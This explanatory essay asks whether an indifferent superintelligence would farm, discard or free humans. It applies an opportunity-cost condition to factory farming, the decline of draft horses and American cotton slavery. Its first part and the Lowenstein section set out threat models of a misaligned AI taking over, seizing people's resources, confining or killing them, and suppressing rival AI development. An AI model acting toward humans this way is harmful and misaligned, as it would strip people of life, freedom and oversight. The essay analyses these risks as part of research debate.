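# Would a superintelligence farm humans? How far cheaper substitutes limit the factory-farming precedent

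## The argument that machines would make farming humans pointless

Factory farming means raising animals indoors in dense confinement to produce meat, eggs or milk at the lowest cost. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) estimates that about 74% of the world's land livestock live this way, some 23 billion animals at any given time. The global figure is uncertain, but national statistics allow a firmer estimate for the United States, where the share is about 99%. Farm owners crowd animals because it lowers the cost of the product, generally not because they hate them, and their accounts don't include what the animals feel. According to Stone Pier Press' *How animals lost out to humans*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari attributes both the modern animal industry and the Atlantic slave trade to indifference.

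Writers on artificial intelligence often cite factory farming as a precedent. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, might relate to people roughly as people relate to hens. In a passage that Quotewise collects, Harari suggests that anyone curious about how superintelligent cyborgs would treat ordinary humans should start with how humans treat animals. He grants that the analogy is imperfect but calls it the best one we can observe. The fear is that an AI with some use for people, and no concern for them, would confine, breed and manage them like livestock to get the most of what it wanted with the fewest resources.

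One reply accepts the indifference and denies the use. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, develop it in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), above all in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. People farm animals because no cheaper source gives them the same product.
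2. A superintelligence would have cheaper means than humans for almost any end.
3. So a superintelligence would not keep humans as livestock.

Premise 1 is meant to explain away the factory-farming precedent. If hens are caged because there is no cheaper way to produce eggs, the cages are evidence of what indifferent owners do when they lack an alternative, but only weak evidence of what they do when they have one. Strictly, the conclusion doesn't need this premise, because it follows from premise 2 and the assumption that an AI with no concern for people would choose the cheaper means. But if people kept farming animals long after a cheaper source of the same product became available, that assumption would look less certain, at least for owners with habits and tastes like ours. Whether meat really lacks a cheaper substitute is open to dispute.

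Premise 2 is a forecast. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares advise starting from what the AI wants and looking for the way to get it that takes the fewest resources, instead of starting from a pleasant outcome and inventing reasons an AI might want it. They cite chess, where a human and a program together beat a human alone but lose to the program alone. They also argue that if a superintelligence valued variety of outlook, it could design a range of AI minds that were more diverse than humanity and took fewer resources to run. But chess is one narrow task, and doing a task better is different from doing it with fewer resources. The premise therefore depends heavily on a further claim, that a superintelligence would find better uses for matter and energy than human bodies.

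*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues instead that an AI with a rich understanding of its world would see many ways for itself and humanity to benefit each other, and would look into these before settling on hostility. Some versions of this arrangement would resemble domestication, with the AI to some extent "farming" people for benefits they might provide later. A possible future benefit can justify spending resources on people now, but only if keeping people takes fewer resources than any other way of preserving that possibility. An AI with the rich understanding the essay describes would also find alternatives to people.

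### The substitution condition

Economists call the value of the best other thing one could do with some resources their opportunity cost. The idea gives a rule for instrumental preservation, which is keeping a being alive because it is useful for some further end and not because anyone cares about it. The rule, here the substitution condition, is that a user keeps a being for a use only while no other use of the same resources serves the user's goal better. In symbols:

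V − U ≥ W

V is the value of what the being yields, and U is the value used up in its upkeep. W is the net value of the best other use of the same matter, energy and space. The user's own goal determines all three, so the being's welfare matters only if the user cares about it or it affects the yield. W is never negative, because the user can leave the resources idle.

In the film *The Matrix*, machines keep people in pods to generate heat and electricity. A human body takes in about 100 watts as food and, by the conservation of energy, cannot give back more than that over any long period. In practice, it gives back less in any useful form. V is therefore smaller than U, so the left side is negative and the condition fails, even without considering what else the machines could do.

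Human bodies in pods would generate little electricity. Nearly all of the 100 watts leaves a resting body as lukewarm heat, and an engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − T(cold)/T(hot) of that heat into electricity, with temperatures in kelvin. For a body at 310 K in a room at 293 K, the limit is about 5.5%, or 5.5 watts. An ordinary steam plant burning the same food would produce about 30 watts, and solar panels on the field where the food grew would produce far more.

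Hens are useful to their owner in a way that the people in the pods are not, because hens turn something the owner has little use for into something the owner wants. Nobody can yet turn grain into a whole egg without a hen. A person in a pod turns food into heat, which the machines could get with fewer resources by burning the food themselves.

W changes more than any other term as an owner's technical skill grows. Soares relies on this in *But why would the AI kill us?* when he answers the objection that people have not killed all the cows. One big reason, he argues, is that people do not yet know how to reassemble a cow's parts into something more useful to them than a cow. By the same reasoning, a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with a person once it could rearrange that person's atoms into a better trading partner. A human would then be competing with everything the same matter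 could become, which includes far more than the machines now on sale. Taken literally, this assumes a control over matter that may or may not be attainable. The condition can fail without that control, since an AI could move land, water and power from people to machines without taking anyone's body apart.

### Symmetry, hens and cows

Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether an AI that cared about symmetry would keep humans around because they have two matching halves and manufacture car wheels, which are very symmetrical. They deliberately chose a neutral example because people have hoped that AIs would value humans for reasons that sound more attractive. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber believed that an AI with a taste for simplicity would love humans for being such good simplifiers, and the company xAI has hoped that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity would value people as a source of both.

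The first step in the argument is that humans would not be the best means to a superintelligence's ends. If it wanted symmetrical objects, for example, it could rearrange a person's atoms into something more symmetrical, or a civilization's atoms into factories that make symmetrical objects faster than people do.

Yudkowsky and Soares then grant, for the sake of argument, that the AI's notion of symmetry is so peculiar that only humans will do. The people now alive would still lose, because the AI would get more of what it wants by cloning the most symmetrical person it could find or by engineering improved humans. It also wouldn't let these humans run around, since that is an inefficient way to store symmetrical objects. They write that "Probably they wind up in farms."

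Egg-laying hens are their model for this second step. Humanity has no more efficient way to make eggs than having chickens lay them, so companies that cared mainly about egg count kept hens in whatever conditions produced the most eggs for the least money. The chickens of a thousand years ago laid too slowly and grew too little meat, so farmers bred them to produce more, and some now have breasts so large that they cannot walk. Where farms have faced pressure to treat chickens better, it has come from people who want cheap eggs but also care at least a little about chickens.

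They expect that even this arrangement will not last. Raising beef takes a great deal of land, and several start-ups are trying to synthesize it directly. If people were better at rearranging atoms, there would be many fewer cows, because people who didn't need their meat and milk would not much enjoy keeping them. This forecast covers only the number of animals, not whether whatever replaced them could suffer too.

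Both steps of the symmetry example follow from the same inequality. The owner drops the animal when W is larger, and otherwise keeps it, raising V by breeding and lowering U by crowding until further crowding would cost more in lost output than it saved. Harari's *Industrial farming is one of the worst crimes in history* describes the result for chickens, which were rare birds of South Asia ten thousand years ago and now live in their billions on almost every continent. He holds that such success brought domesticated animals suffering on a scale no earlier animals had known.

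The argument that humans would be farmed if they were useful assumes that comfort and liberty add little to the yield. This has been true enough of eggs to make cages profitable. But if an AI had a goal that only contented people could serve, it would have a reason to keep them contented even if it were indifferent to their welfare, though it would still look for the way that used the fewest resources.

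### Discarded, confined or free

An AI with effective control of the world could do one of three things with humanity. It could discard people, either by killing them or by taking the resources they live on and letting them die. It could confine them and manage them for some output. Or it could leave them free, with enough resources to run their own lives.

The argument from cheaper substitutes applies to confinement. If V − U is less than W, an indifferent AI gains nothing by farming humans. That shortfall doesn't rule out the first outcome, and if anything makes it more likely, because the AI has a better use for the resources people consume.

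In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say humans could survive alongside a superintelligence only if they stayed useful to it or it cared about them. They note that most of the horses that survived the arrival of the car are around because people like horses. They reject the idea that humans would stay useful, for the reasons above, and think a superintelligence is unlikely to care about humans if companies race ahead as fast as they can.

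Even if people were useful to a superintelligence, their usefulness would be a poor way to secure their freedom. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that two countries both gain from trade when each can refuse it and live on its own production. A dictator who had conquered the other country would still have reason to divide the work efficiently, but whether the conquered people benefited would depend on the dictator's preferences. So if people could do more with a patch of sunlight than a superintelligence could, it could probably force them to do it. Free people would also pose a risk that a well-guarded herd would not. Soares observes that a humanity that had just built one superintelligence might build a second if left alone, and the first would have reason to prevent that.

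### Why low upkeep is not a reason

Keeping people alive would take little energy by the standards of a superintelligence that could harvest the output of stars. At 100 watts each, eight billion human bodies use 800 gigawatts. Growing their food takes much more sunlight than that, and keeping the Earth habitable takes more still. Such a superintelligence might seem likely to supply this energy without noticing.

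*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* argues that an AI would not preserve humans merely because doing so was easy. Almost anyone could keep a pile of forty-one stones at home, but almost nobody does, because almost nobody wants to. Most people likewise don't give sugar to the nearest anthill. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky estimates how little an AI would give up by sparing the Earth. If it had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth's daylight would take about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sunlight it collected. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, then $170 billion, is $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it.

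If V is zero, the inequality fails however small U is, because the left side is negative and W is at least zero. Low upkeep does reduce how much the AI would have to care about people to keep them alive, though how much caring it would take is disputed. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also argues that an all-powerful AI with no motive to keep humans alive would end up killing them, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But it estimates that sparing them would take well under a billionth of the resources the AI would eventually command, mostly through a delay of weeks or months, so a very faint motive could be enough. It puts the chance of some such motive at perhaps 85%, either because training left the AI caring slightly about people or because someone else, such as an alien civilization, would reward it for keeping them. Its overall guess is that, if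 misaligned AI takes over, about half of all people die and outright extinction is about 25% likely.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a similar case in a comment under Soares's post, guessing that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares are far more pessimistic. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. None of these estimates treats people as productive assets. The two sides differ mainly over how likely a superintelligence is to care faintly about humans, and whether that would do any good. Redwood Research itself notes that an AI with such faint concern might still boil the oceans while keeping people in a shelter.

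### Ends that refer to people

Premise 2 covers *almost* any end, but it may not cover ends that involve humans themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction when they say that good treatment could not come from a preference for symmetry, truth or anything else that is "not actually about us". An AI might acquire a preference that is about us, because humans figure heavily in its training. Redwood Research mentions that a misaligned AI could end up fixed on a proxy involving humans, meaning a measurable stand-in that it pursues instead of what its makers wanted. Redwood considers this unlikely to be a large factor in whether people die, but does not dismiss it.

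An AI might want something that refers to humans, such as their approval or knowledge of facts about them. A better generator can replace a human generator because electricity is the same whatever makes it. It is much less clear what could replace a human as the source of a human's approval. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* lists some things an AI with preferences of this general kind might do: edit people to suit its tastes, keep them apart from one another, or digitize their brains to save on matter. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. Still, in each of them the AI keeps something human and economizes on the rest, much as the symmetry-loving AI did once it had to stick with humans. It is therefore unclear whether the argument from cheaper substitutes still holds when what the AI wants refers to humans, or whether it then only favours humans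 who take fewer resources to keep.

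## Working horses and the engine

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief asked whether people might go the way of the horse, which had lost its work to tractors and trucks within living memory. Economists have argued about the comparison ever since. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that two Goldman Sachs analysts had revisited it and concluded that a "job apocalypse" deserved some concern, though not too much. Their conclusion is a forecast about employment, but the outcome for horses is already known. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) counted the animals while cheaper machines took over nearly all their work, so one can see what owners did with an animal they no longer needed.

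### The rise and fall in numbers

The United States had 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840, 12.2 million in 1880, 24.0 million in 1900 and 27.2 million in 1910, according to census figures in USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925), which count two colts as one animal. The date of the peak depends on which animals are included, because cities gave up their horses before farms did. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), an economic history of the tractor's spread, puts the peak on farms at 26.7 million in 1918. It cites estimates that the number of horses off farms was already falling by then, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

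By 1960 fewer than 3 million horses and mules remained on American farms. The country has more horses than that today, but few of them do draft work. EquiManagement's *Horse Industry Statistics Veterinarians Should Know* gives 6.7 million, from the American Horse Council's 2023 study, down from 7.2 million in the council's 2017 report. This figure isn't directly comparable with the older ones, because the council tries to count every horse, including backyard ponies, while USDA's agricultural census leaves out boarding stables and riding schools.

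### Railways made more work for horses

People were predicting the end of the working horse long before the tractor. Canals looked like a threat in the 1750s, because a horse can move about fifty times as much weight by towing a barge as by pulling a cart. The railways came next. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on LessWrong, recounts that twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, but only one by 1833, with trains running. The owner of one coach service had written of "annihilation" in 1831.

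That was about right on routes that competed with a railway. Yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Trains could carry goods only between stations, so carts had to take them to the first station and away from the last. As long-distance freight became cheap, people shipped much more of it, which required many more short hauls by cart. Economists would call the railway a complement to the horse because it made the horse's work more valuable instead of replacing it, much as the cotton gin raised the demand for enslaved field workers.

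According to Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at the Hoover Institution, demand for horses grew with human technology and wealth for most of the roughly 6,000 years since people domesticated them. He thinks the early pessimists were right that technology could replace the horse but underestimated how hard that would be. When a machine took over one task, horses still did the others, and economic growth added work in those tasks faster than the machine removed it from the first.

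### The tractor takes the tasks one by one

The first gasoline tractors went on sale in 1902 and weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds. They plowed well, according to William White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. Plowing took so much power that many farmers kept one or two extra horses just for that season, and an early tractor could replace those. It could not weed between rows of growing corn, so farmers kept their other horses.

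Tractors then became cheaper and able to do more of the horse's work. In 1917 Henry Ford brought out the Fordson, the first mass-produced tractor, and in 1922 he cut its price from $625 to $395. That year International Harvester introduced a shaft that let the tractor's engine drive the machine it was towing. The company's Farmall, of the mid-1920s, stood high enough off the ground to cultivate a growing crop. Rubber tires, available from 1932, made tractors good at hauling, which had been a horse's job. Within six years, 95% of new American tractors had them. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that by the early 1940s most farms no longer required horses. The economist Gross finds that the tractor's spread was limited until it could do more kinds of work. Trucks meanwhile took over freight, though Lowenstein notes that farmers lacked the roads to bring produce to market without a horse until after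 the Second World War.

The horse numbers below for 1920 to 1950 come from *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959), a USDA report. Everything else comes from Olmstead and Rhode.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of pulling power on farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million | 3.6% | 11% |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 13.5% | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 23.1% | 65% |
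| 1950 | 7.8 million | 46.9% | 88% |
| About 1960 | about 3 million | 72.3% | 97% |

The switch to tractors looks slow when measured by the number of farms. In 1940 more than half of American farms had horses or mules and no tractor, and under 5% had a tractor and no horses or mules. This was partly because horses became cheaper as farmers bought tractors. By 1925 a grown horse cost less than half what it had in 1915, after inflation. Feed became cheaper too. Caterpillar dealers in California shipped the horses they took as trade-ins to the South, where the animals helped delay the adoption of tractors.

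The change appeared much earlier in new investment. By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30% of the pulling power farmers added in most years. A farmer with a healthy eight-year-old horse had reason to keep using it, but much less reason to raise another.

A 1915 tractor sales booklet promised that farmers would always keep some horses "to do the light jobs". Csorba's survey found horses doing such jobs in 1956, pulling planters and cultivators. But two-thirds of the farms that still worked their animals did so on fewer than ten days a year.

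### Comparative advantage and three acres of feed

Some economists think a general loss of useful work is close to impossible for people. In 2015 Joel Mokyr and two colleagues argued from the law of comparative advantage that most workers would still have useful tasks even if robots became much more capable. Brad DeLong replied in a World Economic Forum article (2015) that one could have written the same sentence about horses a century earlier.

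A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other work to do that task than another producer would, even if it is worse at the task. In the LessWrong essay's example, a horse can plow 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of freight in a day (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but plowing an acre takes time in which the horse could have hauled 5 ton-miles and the tractor 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in plowing.

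Say a farmer has three acres to plow each day and can sell any spare hauling. Plowing all three acres leaves the tractor two-fifths of the day, enough to haul 20 ton-miles. If the horse plows one of them, the tractor has three-fifths of the day left and hauls 30. The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles a day, even though the tractor is better at every task.

The substitution condition, V − U ≥ W, determines whether the farmer should keep the horse. With invented prices, suppose the horse hauls 10 ton-miles a day at 10 cents each, so V is $1.00 a day. Caring for the horse and growing its feed cost 40 cents, which is U. The land used for that feed would earn 30 cents a day growing something else, which is W. The horse clears 60 cents, more than the 30 its land could earn, so the farmer keeps it. If trucks then halve the price of hauling, V drops to 50 cents and the horse clears only 10, so the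 farmer does better to sell it and plant another crop. The horse still has the same comparative advantage in plowing and still covers its upkeep, but it now clears less than its land could earn in another use.

A grown farm horse ate the crop from about three acres a year. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that between 1880 and 1920, draft animals on American farms ate the crops from roughly 22% of harvested cropland, and those in cities and mines another 5%. The cropland feeding these animals peaked at 93 million acres in 1915 and fell to 5 million by 1960. Farm horses and mules had also grazed some 80 million acres of pasture. Most of it went to dairy cows and beef cattle, which supplied milk and meat that engines could not.

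The horse's decline is hard to explain through land alone. Hay prices fell by half between 1910 and 1930, and the land freed by tractors probably lowered crop prices too, so the acres that fed horses were becoming less valuable in other uses. A reader of the LessWrong essay asked why the horse's work should have lost value even faster than its feed. The author conceded the point and suggested that the other costs of keeping a horse, such as shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time, had not fallen in the same way.

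Labor figures support that suggestion. USDA estimated that in 1944 farmers spent 760 million fewer hours looking after draft animals than in a typical year around 1920, equal to the full-time work of about 380,000 people. So much of what people gained by giving up horses was land and their own time.

### What became of the surplus animals

Farm records suggest that, at least until the 1940s, the number of horses fell mostly because breeders bred fewer of them. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares instead describe a "massive upsurge in death" among horses in the early twentieth century.

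Olmstead and Rhode track breeders' decisions using the ratio of a grown horse's price to the cost of raising a colt. When the ratio is below one, buying a horse is cheaper than raising one. The ratio fell sharply in the early 1920s, and breeding fell with it. They estimate that a lasting 10% drop in the ratio cut the number of colts per horse by about 7 to 9%. Breeders could respond quickly because they controlled nearly every mating. In 1920 the country had over 8 million geldings and only 129,000 stallions.

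By 1931, the USDA was warning that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts needed each year to maintain the population. That shortfall, about 650,000 a year, was close to how fast the population had been shrinking in the 1920s, so old age could account for most of the decline. The average age of the remaining animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935.

Slaughter came later. In 1940 the number of horses and mules on farms fell by 314,000, and federally inspected plants slaughtered about 19,000, or 6% of that figure. From 1948 to 1958 the share averaged around 40%. The number slaughtered peaked at 357,000 in 1952, and most of the meat in this period went into dog and cat food. These percentages overstate the share of dying horses that were slaughtered, because Csorba divides by the net fall in numbers, which leaves out deaths offset by births. But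 the figures also leave out animals killed outside inspected plants and the city horses that disappeared before 1925.

Olmstead and Rhode think affection made some difference here. Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor, when sending horses to slaughter was still uncommon. Fondness might lead a farmer to feed an old mare until she died, but it had little effect on the size of the next generation, which depended on whether raising a colt was profitable.

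### Lowenstein's use of the case

Lowenstein feared what very powerful AI might do, and he wrote a working paper on the horse to persuade people to take the threat seriously. In it, horses stand for humans and humans for the AI. People might prosper alongside AI for a long time, as horses did alongside steam, and then become obsolete once machines could do nearly everything people do. The AI could be a threat without being hostile, if it had a better use for people's resources. In an interview about the paper, he calls the opportunity cost of preserving something neither useful nor valued for itself "extremely high", and he recommends dramatically slowing or halting the development of advanced AI.

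The paper also argues that neither trade based on comparative advantage nor competition among several superintelligences would be likely to protect people. The history of the horse fits both points. Horses had millions of owners, who competed with one another and never agreed to get rid of them. Competition made it harder for a farmer to afford an idle horse, because a neighbor who had switched to a tractor could sell grain for less.

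Lowenstein observes that people were always fond of horses, but not fond enough to set aside huge areas of land for them forever. Affection did support a smaller population, kept, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, because people like horses. Current figures support this. The American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) found about 3,100 traditional working horses among some 93,000 in its household surveys, or roughly 3%. Most of the others were for recreation, racing or competition.

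"Liking" covers two kinds of demand, though. Some owners love a particular horse. Others may care only about prize money, and keep racehorses because spectators want to watch horses run and wouldn't accept a substitute. Neither kind of demand is guaranteed to last. Registrations in the main American breeds fell by 55% between 2001 and 2022. Yudkowsky and Soares add that fewer real horses would have survived if people could buy artificial ones that were cheaper, more loving and more fun to ride. Nobody sells such a horse, so this is a guess, but the substitution condition would lead to the same guess for any use that doesn't require a real horse.

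### Where people differ from horses

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, objects that horses basically had one job, while human work is spread across an economy in which savings in one place become spending in another. When machines make goods cheaper, people spend more on services that involve other people. To estimate a lower limit on labor's share of income, he supposes that AI takes 85% of the economy and that the remaining 15% of spending goes to services such as surgery, elder care and live performance, in which human labor makes up at least 30% of the value. Labor would then receive at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%, of what might be a much larger total.

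The phrase "one job" slightly understates the range of work horses did, since over the centuries they moved between war, coaching, towing barges and farm work as technology changed. Albrecht's larger point holds for an economy in which people do the spending, but it weakens if a superintelligence controls most of the resources, because his lower limit depends on people preferring to be served by humans. For that limit to hold, an AI would have to share the preference or leave the money with people who do.

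This makes property the most important of the differences. A horse ate what its owner gave it, but a person with land or savings can buy food without a job. Even if people lost all useful work, those who owned property, and anyone they supported, need not starve. But ownership works only while someone enforces it. A superintelligence with effective control could ignore property rights, and an indifferent one would respect them only if that served its goals, for instance if it got more by taxing people than by taking everything at once.

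Horses couldn't vote or strike. The Horse Association of America acted as a kind of lobby for them and blamed the tractor for farm bankruptcies in the early 1920s, but it did not stop their decline. People can do far more to protect themselves. They can regulate AI companies or refuse to hand over control, and these powers could prevent a superintelligence from ever being able to treat them like surplus horses. The same powers would matter much less once a superintelligence was able to do so and no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

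People can also learn new work and use new tools, which horses could do only to a small degree, although breeders did make them heavier and stronger. The LessWrong essay includes a toy model in which technology that helps human workers competes with technology that replaces them. In the model, people stay employed above subsistence if the first kind improves fast enough. If it improves by 1 or 2% a year while full automation improves by 10% or more, human labor eventually becomes obsolete. Retraining helps little against a superintelligence, because it can learn the new job too.

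The remaining difference, control over breeding, probably makes the human case worse. A farmer who stopped breeding horses could give the old ones light work until they died, and in the twenty years after 1920 the horse population fell by 44% with little need for slaughter. Keeping the old horses cost little because feed had lost much of its value. People decide for themselves whether to have children, and they live several times as long as horses. An indifferent AI that wanted their land could prevent births and wait most of a century, but if it had a good use for the land in the meantime, it would have a reason not to wait.

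## Enslaved cotton workers, the gin and the mechanical picker

The idea that machines could make slaves unnecessary goes back at least to Aristotle's *Politics*, written around 350 BC. Aristotle classed a slave as a living tool. He wrote that if every tool could do its own work, with shuttles weaving and plectrums playing the lyre unguided, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves." This condition is demanding because it covers every tool. Aristotle added that a shuttle only makes cloth, while a slave helps a household to live, so a loom that ran itself would still have left a household slave with other work.

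He also believed that some people were slaves by nature and better off with a master, and that masters used slaves and tame animals in much the same way. His remark about shuttles is therefore only about what a master would want. American cotton is a test of that remark, because machines took over the work one task at a time and the beings that owners kept for their usefulness were people.

### The gin and the picking bottleneck

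Raw cotton is full of seeds, which must be removed before spinning. One person could clean about a pound a day by hand. Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 combed the seeds from the fiber and, according to Searchable Museum's *King Cotton*, raised that to about 50 pounds. Enslaved people still planted, weeded and picked the cotton by hand, and picking now limited how much a plantation could sell.

Suppose a worker can pick enough in a day to make p pounds of clean cotton, and can clean c pounds in a day. Each pound then takes 1/p + 1/c days of work, so daily output per worker is:

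1 / (1/p + 1/c)

Let p be 10, an invented figure. Before the gin, with c at 1, a worker produces 0.9 pounds a day. With c at 50, the worker produces 8.3 pounds. Output per worker rises ninefold although nobody picks any faster, and picking goes from 9% of the working day to 83%. An even better gin would add little, because output per worker cannot pass 10 pounds a day until something else does the picking.

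Whether owners want more workers or fewer depends on how much more cotton they can sell. A planter with a fixed order to fill would have needed only a ninth as many people. But Williamson and Cain, in *Measuring Slavery in 2016 Dollars*, point out that better spinning and weaving machines in England had greatly increased the demand for cotton. They credit these machines, along with the gin, with reviving American demand for slaves, after some delegates to the Constitutional Convention of 1787 had expected slavery to die out. Railways similarly created more work for carthorses.

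The crop figures in the table below are from FRED's *Cotton Crop for United States*, hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, except the 1790 figure, which is from Macmillan's *Growth of Cotton Production in the United States, 1790–1830*. The population figures are from Bourne, an economist at Carleton College. The prices of enslaved people, in dollars of the time, are from Sutch's *Slave prices, value of the slave stock, and annual estimates*, whose series of averages begins in 1804.

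| Year | Cotton crop (thousands of 500-pound bales) | Enslaved people in the South | Average price of an enslaved person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 3 | 0.65 million | no figure |
| 1800 | 73 | 0.85 million | $308 (in 1804) |
| 1810 | 178 | 1.10 million | $277 |
| 1820 | 335 | 1.51 million | $393 |
| 1830 | 732 | 1.98 million | $273 |
| 1840 | 1,348 | 2.48 million | $377 |
| 1850 | 2,136 | 3.20 million | $377 |
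| 1860 | 3,841 | 3.95 million | $778 |

Between 1800 and 1860, the cotton crop grew more than fiftyfold while the enslaved population grew less than fivefold. Part of the gap arose because owners moved enslaved people into cotton. Mississippi's enslaved population grew from 17,000 in 1810 to 437,000 in 1860, according to Engerman, Sutch and Wright's *Slavery*.

Picking also became faster, but owners did not want fewer pickers as a result. Using records from 142 plantations, Olmstead and Rhode found in *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy* that the amount a person picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862. They attribute this mainly to new cotton varieties, while Searchable Museum attributes it to higher quotas and the terror of the whip. Both could have contributed, since a better plant raises how much a person can pick and an overseer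 with a whip can force people closer to that limit.

The gin wasn't the only influence on the price of enslaved people. Congress closed the Atlantic slave trade in 1808, which would have raised prices by itself, but births more than made up for the lost imports. The enslaved population more than tripled between 1810 and 1860, which should have pushed prices down, yet the average price nearly tripled. Bourne finds a significant rise even after allowing for inflation. Demand must have grown faster than the population, though not steadily. The average price fell by more than half between 1837 and 1844 and didn't pass its 1837 level until 1856.

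### Prices and profit in 1860

These prices bear on the substitution condition, V − U ≥ W. Williamson and Cain explain that a buyer paid for the output he expected from a person over a lifetime, less the cost of food, clothing and shelter. That is V − U, summed over the years and discounted at the rate the money could earn elsewhere, which is how W enters the price. Bourne puts the return on slaves at about 10%, similar to other investments. At that rate, assuming twenty more years of work, the price is about 8.5 times yearly V − U.

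In New Orleans, a healthy young enslaved man sold for about $560 in 1844 and $1,510 in 1860. By a rough estimate, buyers expected him to bring in $66 a year above his upkeep in 1844 and $178 in 1860.

For people who were old or infirm, V − U could be negative. Bourne notes that owners had an incentive to free these people and leave the public to support them, which is one reason most Southern states had begun to restrict the freeing of slaves by the 1830s. Being freed in this way could mean being abandoned. Owners very rarely freed anyone else. The 1860 census counted 3,018 people whose owners had freed them, fewer than one in a thousand enslaved people.

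Historians argued for decades about whether slavery was still profitable by 1860. Some, following the early twentieth-century historian Ulrich Phillips, thought the record prices showed that it was not, because buyers had to spend so much on each worker. Engerman and colleagues answer that prices had swung just as widely twice before, and that buyers set them according to the profit they expected. They report that almost every economic study since 1958 has supported this. Even Eugene Genovese, who had long argued that planters kept slaves for prestige, came to accept that slavery was probably profitable. The economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman projected in 1974 that, had slavery continued, prices would have risen by more than another 50% by 1890.

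Bourne considers the dispute over whether slavery was profitable largely settled, but not the one over whether it was efficient. Fogel and Engerman calculated that slave farms in the newer cotton states produced 53% more than free farms from the same land, labor and equipment. Critics challenged their data and inferences, and some argue that owners grew rich by taking what workers produced, without any gain in efficiency. The argument about an indifferent AI depends on the owner's profit.

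### War and law

Slavery therefore ended while it was still profitable. Abraham Lincoln issued the Emancipation Proclamation in 1863 and the Thirteenth Amendment followed in 1865, when nobody had yet built a cotton-picking machine good enough to sell. Enslaved people could still pick as much cotton as before, but their prices began to fall as soon as buyers doubted that slavery would survive the war. The average price of a man of prime age in New Orleans fell from $1,381 in 1861 to $1,116 in 1862, and by the end of the war enslaved people sold for a small fraction of their 1860 price.

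Cotton growers still needed pickers after slavery ended. According to FRED's series, the crop fell from 4.5 million bales in 1861 to 0.3 million in 1864, but passed its 1860 level by 1870. It reached 10 million bales in 1894, when people still picked cotton by hand.

Northern states began abolishing slavery when the region had little factory industry. Vermont abolished it in 1777, New York passed its emancipation act in 1799 and New Jersey passed one in 1804. Some optimists about technology suggest that the United States outlawed slavery because industrialization meant much of the country no longer needed it to create wealth, but these dates fit that explanation poorly even in the North. Enslaved people had never made up much more than 5% of the North's population, so abolition threatened fewer fortunes there than in the South.

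Southern industry could use slave labor. Richmond's enslaved population grew during the 1850s because its iron and tobacco works used enslaved workers, and in 1847 free workers at the city's Tredegar Iron Works went on strike against the practice. But the number of enslaved people fell in six of ten Southern cities between 1820 and 1860. The historian Richard Wade thought that cities made slaves too hard to control, while the economist Claudia Goldin argued that cotton planters were outbidding city owners for them. Engerman and colleagues think the evidence tends to favor Goldin, because slave prices were rising in both town and country.

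Industrialization more plausibly contributed to abolition by strengthening the North than by replacing the people who picked cotton. Williamson and Cain observe that Northern farming and industry outgrew the slave economy, so each slave represented a shrinking share of the nation's economic power. Industrialization may have helped the North prosper without slavery and become strong enough to defeat the South, which depended on it.

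Nobody can say how long slavery would have lasted without the war. Engerman and colleagues find that recorded escapes were few and revolts were not becoming more frequent, which suggests that owners had reason for their confidence. But states and nations had been moving toward abolition for almost a century, and once the war began, plantation discipline broke down wherever the fighting came near. American slavery ended before any slaveholder had to choose between enslaved workers and a working picking machine, so the case does not directly test what an owner would have done.

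### The mechanical picker

Cotton picking was hard to mechanize. Inventors had been trying to build a mechanical picker since 1850 or earlier, and Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting* counts more than 1,800 patents over the following century. Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton* describes how Angus Campbell, a Chicago inventor, built his first picker in 1889 and traveled south every year for two decades to test improvements, but his machines kept collecting too much trash with the cotton. In 1938, Scientific American's *Machines Pick Cotton, But* still expected very slow adoption and no "economic revolution".

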